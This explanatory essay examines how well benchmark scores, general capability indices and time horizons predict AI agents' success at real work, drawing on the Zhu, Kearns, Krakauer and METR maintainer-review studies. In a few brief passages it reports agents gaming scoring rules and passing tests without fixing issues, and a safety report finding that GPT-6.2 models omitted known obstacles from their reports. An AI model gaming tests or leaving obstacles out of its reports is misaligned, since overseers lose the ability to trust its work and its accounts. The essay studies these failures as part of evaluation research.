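# Predicting whether AI agents succeed at real tasks, beyond their problem-solving ability

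## What is predicted, and from what

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal, a browser or a desktop to work on a task over many steps. Companies now give agents practical work, from repairing software to building financial models, and often choose between them by test scores. Those scores have risen fast, but success at the work has been harder to predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own capability index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

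### Agents and scaffolds

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses completing a user's tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls a language model at fixed points in a script might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The agents that people use for office work or writing software mostly satisfy both.

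A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time or money. The scaffold also supplies the agent's standing instructions and any memory that lasts from one step to the next.

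A test score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, suspect that some scaffolds hold models back. One example is APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. Its scaffold offers 79 tools, which the model has to add and remove as it works. Many are thin wrappers around well-known Python libraries for office documents, so the model must learn a new syntax for something it could probably do directly. Brand and Burnham think a plain coding scaffold would get better results, but they offer no measurement. If they are right, a company that uses the same model in a better scaffold will get better results than the score suggests.

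### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The simplest rule is to check an answer against a key. For code, the usual rule is a set of tests that the finished program must pass. Longer work needs some kind of judgement. In APEX-Agents, a language model checks the agent's answer against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer contains. A program or model that scores an agent's work without human judgement, as this one does, is called an automated grader. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare the agent's product with a human professional's and pick the better one or call a tie.

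Small changes to the scoring rule can change the results considerably. Brand and Burnham report GDPval results as of February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied on 74 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, on 71 per cent. If only wins count, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, so the same judgements put the two models ten points apart instead of three.

An agent can also satisfy a fixed rule without doing the intended task, and Lassiter and Bent report that evaluations seldom detect or penalise such shortcuts. Even a benchmark without shortcuts can be easier than the job. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one prompt and returns one set of outputs, and nobody answers its questions or changes the brief halfway. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they do not think that even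 very high scores would show that agents can take over whole jobs.

### One number per model

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100. A general index avoids this problem by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as based on nearly 40 benchmarks.

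Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method. Their difficulty was that most models have taken only a few of the same tests. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. So they assumed that each model *m* has a single capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a single difficulty *D*, on one common scale, and that

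score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is the benchmark's slope, a measure of how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On the scale in the paper GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, the formula gives GPT-4 about 23 per cent and GPT-5 about 88.

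A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties by starting them all at zero and adjusting them until the formula's scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model gets a high capability if it does well on benchmarks that other models fail, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty if capable models fail it.

Only differences between scores on such a scale are meaningful. For convenience, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but trails it by three points on a rival index from Artificial Analysis, according to the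 AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, a pattern that statisticians summarise as a general factor. But the ranking on a particular skill can differ from the overall ranking. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but at 164 against 167 on software engineering. A company that used the general index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overrates their models.

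### Time horizons

The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled human needs, which an employer would recognise, whereas a benchmark percentage has no obvious meaning outside that benchmark.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, researchers first time skilled people on tasks that range from very short to many hours long. The agent then attempts the same tasks. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures, relating its probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the human time at which it reaches 50 per cent.

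A hypothetical agent whose curve crosses 50 per cent at two hours might, with a fairly typical shape of curve, complete 77 per cent of half-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour ones. Its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would then be only about 24 minutes, which is the more relevant figure for an employer who needs reliable work. The horizon is not how long the agent runs, since it may finish a two-hour task in minutes. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its curve crosses 50 per cent somewhere beyond the longest task, where there are no data to constrain the estimate.

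### Predictor and criterion

Psychologists who study hiring call the score known beforehand the predictor. They call the real outcome it should forecast the criterion, which for an AI agent might be whether a software project accepts its code or whether a client would pay for its design. Predictive validity is how closely the two go together. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, which is 1 when outcomes plotted against scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor accounts for.

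Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with known time horizons to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the line on the rest. Their capability score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, against a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is a strong result and a good argument for pooling benchmarks, but time horizons are also measured on a set of test tasks, so the method predicts one test result from others. Ho and colleagues also caution that small samples can easily produce very high figures. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, reached 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a known time horizon.

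Incremental validity is how much a second predictor improves the forecast once the first is in use. Suppose a benchmark score alone accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in agents' success at some job, and adding a record of how often each agent checks its own work raises this to 70 per cent. The record's incremental validity is then six percentage points. A second benchmark that ranks the agents exactly as the first did may add nothing, even if it predicts well on its own.

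Such correlations weaken when one compares only candidates of similar ability, an effect called range restriction. Suppose that, across all agents of the past few years, test scores account for 64 per cent of the variation in performance at the work, as in the last example, and everything else, including luck, accounts for the other 36. The correlation is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. Among only the newest agents, the scores might be spread a quarter as widely. Variation is proportional to the square of the spread, so the part due to the scores shrinks to a sixteenth, from 64 units to 4, while the other 36 stay the same. The scores now account for 4 units in 40, and the correlation drops to 0.32, even though the test and the work are the same.

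Anyone choosing among current models is in this situation. The top of the index rose by some 37 points from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at about 137, to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But the three models in Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lay within four points of one another. When scores are this close, the order of the models can be in doubt. Epoch recently switched to a Bayesian model for calculating the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-founded ranges of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that on the new method GPT-6 Astra has a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

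A weak correlation among the newest models is thus poor evidence that ability does not matter, but it does mean that ability is not enough to choose between them. In the worked example, nine tenths of the remaining variation comes from something other than the score. Part of that may be luck, which nothing can predict. A second predictor could help explain the rest.

### Ranking and level

A benchmark score can predict ranking (which agent does better) without predicting level (what share of tasks an agent completes). Suppose three agents score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on a benchmark and complete 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the real tasks a company gives them. The correlation is perfect, so a manager could use the benchmark to pick the best agent. But using the same scores to decide how much work to hand over would overestimate each agent's completion rate by 60 percentage points.

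A benchmark can also get the average level right but reverse the ranking, as it would if agents with scores of 30, 20 and 10 went on to complete 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the work. A correlation would show that the ranking was wrong, but it can't show whether the level is wrong, because adding 60 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Three agents are too few to prove much, because a meaningless score would put them in the right order one time in six.

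Real results can resemble the first example. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents (30 per cent) and the Remote Labor Index (4 per cent). Someone who predicted the Remote Labor Index result from the APEX-Agents result alone would have picked the right leader but overestimated its score several times over.

In principle, a constant error is easy to fix by subtracting 60 from every score. But someone must first measure agents on the real work to know how much to subtract, and the same correction may not work for other tasks or next year's models.

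### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

People usually read a benchmark score as a measure of ability, but success at real tasks also depends on disposition, which is what an agent tends to do. Success under favourable conditions is enough to show that an agent can do something, while learning what it tends to do requires watching many ordinary runs and counting how often each behaviour occurs.

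OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models, for example, found that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An agent that knows of an obstacle is able to mention it, and whether it does matters a great deal to anyone relying on the report. A test that grades only the finished product would miss the omission. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". That is one user's impression, and he went on using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

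In practice, benchmark scores reflect dispositions as well as ability. An agent that gives up early will score below its ability, and one that exploits the scoring rule may score above it. A single failure at work is not necessarily a sign of a disposition, because it may come from the scaffold, an unclear request or chance.

The first question is how well benchmark scores predict success at real work, both which agents do better and how often each one succeeds. The second is how much the prediction improves when we also know an agent's shortcuts, biases from training, planning failures and habits. A habit is useful for prediction only if we can measure it before the work begins, it persists across tasks, and it improves on the prediction from the score alone.

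## How far a general score predicts scores on work benchmarks

Other benchmark scores are the easiest outcome to forecast from benchmark scores, because leaderboards hold thousands of them and few people have measured agents on real jobs. Several newer benchmarks imitate paid work, and a general index should at least predict scores on those. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, a single-author preprint, using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself under the same conditions.

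The snapshot dates from 6 July 2026 and covers 421 model configurations. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Eight of the twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific problems and coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four economic:

- GDPval, which the leaderboard scores by comparing models' work head to head
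- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line
- τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user
- τ³-Banking, in which an agent handles banking requests and must follow policy while working from a large collection of documents

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results rest on those 96.

### Extracting a general factor

Factor analysis starts from correlations. Among the 96 configurations every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Factor analysis tries to explain such a pattern by a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that each affect many scores at once. With a single factor, the formula is

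score(*m*, *b*) = λ × *g* + *e*

where *g* is the standing of model *m* on the factor, λ is the loading of benchmark *b* (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. The scores are first put on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula implies that they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A program looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations together. With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each of them.

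The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes one dimension, whereas factor analysis can estimate how many dimensions the data support. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random numbers in a table of the same size. A dimension's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, out of a total of twelve units, one for each benchmark. The first dimension had an eigenvalue of 9.53, while random numbers exceed 1.79 only one time in twenty. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random numbers can reach, so Zhu kept a single factor.

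To measure how dominant that factor is, Zhu also extracted three factors. The squared loadings summed to 7.79 on the first, 2.34 on the second and 0.32 on the third, so the first factor accounts for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share. The exact percentage should not carry much weight, because it would be 100 by construction with only one factor and rises to 90.2 when each model appears only once. But one factor dominates in every version of the analysis, as Zhu had predicted.

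### Two failed hypotheses

Two of the four hypotheses Zhu fixed before the analysis failed, including one about release dates. Newer models score higher on nearly everything, which could make unrelated benchmarks rise together. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505). To remove the effect of release date, Zhu fitted a line from it to each benchmark's scores, kept only how far each model fell above or below the line, and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, a drop of 14.9 points, which was just short of the 15 the plan required.

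This narrow miss means little, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, and using one entry per model gives a drop of 24.1. Zhu also admits setting the threshold after misreading an earlier study. Nor can the adjustment separate the passage of time from real progress, since later models are better partly because their developers learned how to improve them.

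Zhu also expected the four economic benchmarks to form their own factor once the effect of release date was removed, but parallel analysis again kept only one factor. In the three-factor version, the four did load mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01, but that factor isn't specific to paid work. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded mainly on it, and its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of two economic benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had moved from the economic group to scientific coding after writing the plan, had a loading of 0.82.

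### Hiding a benchmark and predicting it

An employer may not care whether work benchmarks form a separate factor, as long as other scores predict them. Zhu's last hypothesis was about this kind of prediction. In the test, a program hides one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, and divides the 96 configurations into five groups. It uses four groups to extract factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fit a formula that predicts GDPval scores from those factors. It then applies the formula to the fifth group and records the errors. The program repeats this for every group and every economic benchmark. Because it extracts the factors again each time, nothing about the models in the fifth group can leak into the formula.

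Zhu compared five sets of predictors. The errors are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark.

| Predictor | Share of variation accounted for (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

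The plain average predicts very well, leaving 22.9 per cent of the variation unexplained. The three factors reduce this by about a sixth, to 19.2 per cent. The hypothesis was about this comparison. (One passage in Zhu's methods labels the baseline with the number of the first-factor predictor, but the results table and the written procedure both use the average.) The three factors lower squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so Zhu counts the hypothesis as supported. GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking each showed a gain, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

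An average gives every benchmark the same weight, while a formula with three factors can give more weight to the kind of ability the hidden benchmark depends on. This helps with academic benchmarks too. The average gain on the eight non-economic ones was 0.048, larger than on the economic ones. A single score loses some information about every benchmark, but there is no sign that it loses more about work benchmarks than about the others.

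Parallel analysis could miss this extra information because, with only 96 configurations, it would have kept a second factor only if that factor accounted for as much variation as one and a half benchmarks. A much smaller pattern can still improve a forecast.

The gain is less secure than its interval suggests, because it depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main result uses ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and penalises large weights. Elastic net, a similar method, gave nearly the same gain. Random forests and gradient boosting instead sort models with a series of yes-or-no rules. With these methods, the three factors predicted worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu prefers the linear methods because they had smaller errors throughout. That is reasonable,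 since sorting rules usually need more than 96 cases, but the plan had not named a method. The plain average predicted about as well under all four methods, with a typical error of 0.49 under random forests and 0.53 under gradient boosting, against 0.47 under ridge regression.

The test is also easier than it sounds, because related benchmarks stayed in the data. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained, and Terminal-Bench Hard remained when the formula predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would be a stricter test.

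### Why the first factor alone predicts poorly

The 0.110 for the first factor is the odd figure in the table. This factor accounts for three quarters of the shared variation, so it should predict about as well as an average, but it does far worse. Zhu does not explain this directly, though the formulas in an appendix suggest a reason.

Zhu extracted three factors and then rotated them, that is, redefined them so that each corresponds to a clearer group of benchmarks. In the date-adjusted version, the first factor corresponds to agentic and work-like tasks, the second to academic knowledge, and the third to physics and other hard reasoning. Rotated factors can correlate, and two of the three pairs did, at about 0.7. General ability is therefore spread across all three factors after rotation instead of being concentrated in the first.

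The prediction test also calculates each model's factor scores with a formula that, in effect, removes from each factor what it shares with the other two. The first score then measures roughly how much better a model is at agentic tasks than expected from its other results. If there were only two factors, correlated at 0.7, the first score would be proportional to the model's standing on the first factor minus 0.7 times its standing on the second. A model one standard deviation above average on both would get 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. A model that is average on the first and one standard deviation below average on the second would get 0 + 0.7, or 0.7, a higher score even though it is weaker on both factors.

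A number like that is nearly useless alone. When the formula has all three scores, it can add the shared part back, so the three together predict well. Zhu used a different calculation for the link with release date, one that keeps the shared part, which is why the "first factor" could track release dates closely and still predict poorly. Zhu also notes that the direction of the first factor is only weakly determined in these data, which may weaken its predictions further. The low figure is therefore not evidence against general ability, which the plain average measures better.

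### What the general factor consists of

Researchers found a general factor in language models before agents were common. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, against 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. The tests themselves may explain part of the difference from humans, because many were very long, which reduces chance error, and some were near duplicates, such as European and American history, which correlated at 0.97. None of the tests involved an agent at work. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

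Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size rather than a measure of general ability. Across 4,395 openly available models tested on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle, the first factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation. The number of parameters, the usual measure of model size, explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor.

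Size is clearly part of the explanation, but the evidence that it explains nearly everything is weak. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between the puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. His preferred statistical model includes size and splits the dominant factor into two, of 41 and 36 per cent, from which he concludes that the general factor was an illusion. But that model also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for limits at the top and bottom of the scale. The same model without size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the transformation probably accounts for most of the change.

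For a forecast, it may not matter whether the part that general scores and work benchmark scores share is ability, size or recency, as long as the candidate models differ in it. But a score that mainly separates large models from small ones and new models from old ones is little help in choosing between two large models released in the same month.

### When the candidates are alike

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, offers some evidence on how the general factor changes when models are compared over shorter periods. Of the 39 models he collected scores for, released from 2019 to 2025, 19 had results on the same five benchmarks. Among those 19, the general factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and for 77 per cent after he removed the effect of release date. He then used four benchmarks to compare models within separate periods. The general factor accounted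 for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next half-year, and 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards.

Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models are specialising, with some better at long reasoning and others at recall, though he says four models are too few to confirm it. Chance could also explain the result. Models from one period are closer together in ability, and several had nearly reached the top of the older benchmarks, so chance differences make up more of the remaining variation. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with scores on the four benchmarks, the dominant dimension still accounted for 93 per cent of the variation.

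His other evidence for specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After he subtracted the general dimension from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the general dimension weights the five almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming.

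Range restriction affects Zhu's forecast in the same way. If the plain averages of the configurations on a buyer's shortlist were spread half as widely as those of Zhu's 96, the average would account for a quarter as much variation in work-benchmark scores. Its share of the total variation would fall from 77 per cent to about 46 per cent.

This may also explain a finding that seems to contradict Zhu's. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that general benchmarks correlate only weakly with SWE-bench Verified, on which agents repair reported faults in real software. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, differed by 30 points on the software benchmark. But a two-point range is too narrow for MMLU scores to predict much. Zhu's models had a much wider range of scores, and an average of eleven benchmarks has less random error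 than a single benchmark.

The two studies also addressed different questions. Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the agent scores from versions that had been trained further. Developers differ in that further training, and it can change how a model works as an agent, which the earlier score can't reflect. The study's result is a good reason not to judge a half-finished model by MMLU, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a finished model's average predicts its work scores.

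### Predicting from a profile of abilities

If one number loses information, a profile of several abilities might predict better. Zhu's three factors are a simple profile. They predicted GDPval scores especially well, accounting for 88 per cent of the variation, but some models' scores were still far from the predictions. Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored more than one standard deviation higher than expected, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored lower than expected. Some of these misses may be due to chance, and others to something that the other benchmarks don't measure.

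In a harder test of profiles, Kearns hid one kind of puzzle, estimated five abilities from the other eighteen, and used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the hidden puzzle to fit the link between those abilities and its scores. He then predicted the top 20 per cent. A company faces a similar problem when it wants to know how a new and stronger model will do. The average squared error was 1.156 for his profiles, 1.473 for an older kind of profile and 3.561 for model size alone. The difference between the two kinds of profile could easily be chance (*p* = 0.637). Both had larger errors on the top scores than on the scores used for fitting, so a profile that fits existing models may be less accurate for the next one.

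Another approach is to test abilities that resemble the work. Qin and colleagues took records of successful software repairs and web research, showed a base model the first part of a record, and asked it to choose the next plan or write the next command. They made some of the wrong answers by reordering, removing or adding steps in a correct plan. They report that the results correlate closely with later performance as an agent. Some of that accuracy may come from the resemblance, because they built part of the software questions from SWE-bench Lite, which is closely related to the benchmark they were predicting. Resemblance is not a flaw in a predictor, but a test that works because it resembles one job may not help with another. Zhu describes a similar attempt by Wan and colleagues, who built benchmarks for particular occupations. These matched or beat general benchmarks at predicting GDPval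 scores in most comparisons, but only ten models were compared.

Haznitrama and colleagues instead adapted three psychological tests that don't resemble office work. In one, a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Scores on the tests correlated with general benchmarks but also reflected abilities that those benchmarks miss. The scores varied a good deal between runs. On an easy version with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.38. An employer would want to know about this inconsistency, which an average hides, but it may not carry over from hidden tokens to the employer's tasks.

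### Benchmarks predicting benchmarks

The outcome in all of these studies is another test score. Zhu's figure of 77 per cent shows that models that do well on most of the leaderboard also do well on its work benchmarks. The same organisation ran all twelve benchmarks with the same software, which may make the scores agree more closely than they would with results from a company's own scaffold. τ²-Bench simulates the user, and an agent passes if the database ends up in the right state.

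Zhu accepts this limit and calls for independent assessments of agents on natural professional tasks, with checks on the accuracy of any automated grader. The figures also show only how agents rank, not how much of their finished work would be good enough for an employer to use, because Zhu rescaled every benchmark to an average of zero before the analysis.

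## Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Maintainers, the developers in charge of a software project, read each proposed change and decide whether it is good enough to merge (add to the project). Their decisions are a natural criterion for judging a coding agent. In March 2026, METR compared these decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which AI companies had reported results for almost every major model. It found that maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

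### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Each task is based on an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

Two sets of tests then run on the patched code, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The agent sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

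OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague descriptions or unfair tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers reviewed the tasks, with three assigned to each. Even a fair test checks only the program's behavior in the cases it covers, while maintainers also care whether the code is readable to others and follows the project's conventions.

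### What the maintainers decided

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the whole set. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches for a separate check, and in the main analysis it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed.

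METR hid each patch's author from the maintainers, though they may sometimes have guessed it from the style. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Unlike in ordinary review, they couldn't run a project's usual automatic checks, because the code was too old, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the agents.

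Reviewers do not always agree, even about good code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, because the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90 per cent of the way to acceptance on average. Even an agent that matched the human developers could therefore expect to get only about 68 per cent of its patches accepted, and METR corrected for this with

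adjusted rate = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

Before the correction for strict or inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score. After the correction, it was 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7), so such reviewing explains about 11 of the 35 points. The two gaps together imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the correction.

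The standard error is too small because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 55 and 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The correction also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they accepted some human patches because they recognised them from their project's history, the 68 per cent is too high and the agents' adjusted results are somewhat too low. But neither problem seems large enough to close the gap.

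### Why they turned working code down

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Some did not properly fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests written to check the fix.

METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptance. About 85 per cent of the human patches reached 80 per cent. The agents' scores were still about half their test scores, so maintainers being fussy about final details does not explain the gap.

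METR also converted both kinds of result into time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
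| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is level with the oldest model on the maintainers' decisions. The exact order in the last column isn't reliable, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond the data. METR considers only the overall drop robust. But the reasons for rejection also show that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The test scores didn't reflect this difference, as GPT-5 passed the tests on one more task than Claude Opus 4.

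The Anthropic models improved in different ways from one release to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, but many of its failures now involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. If so, these problems come more from the agents' tendencies than from limits on their ability, and a company could remove some of them without a stronger model.

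In August 2025, METR had found similar problems in larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two big open-source projects and passed the tests in 38 per cent of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had a fault in its main functionality.

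An agent's rejected patch can still save time if repairing it is quicker than starting again, which a count of accepted patches does not capture. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four patches ready, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers spent on an average issue. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects.

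### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing, rising benchmark scores also exaggerate progress. METR fitted a straight line to each measure by release date and found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 20, which means the gap may not be growing.

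The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, a late model with weak code quality. When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. Without the correction for strict reviewers, the difference looks more certain, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6. But part of that difference is automatic, because if reviewers accept only 68 per cent of good patches, the acceptance rate will rise by only about two thirds of any real improvement.

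There is much better evidence that the gap exists, since it appears in all three projects. It is 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Only one or two people reviewed each project's patches, so these differences may come from the reviewers as much as from the code. Either way, a 24-point correction could be far off for another project.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The issues were old, and all the patches came from one scaffold, which Epoch AI has since replaced with one that gets much better results. The newest model METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The 24 points are therefore not an estimate for current agents.

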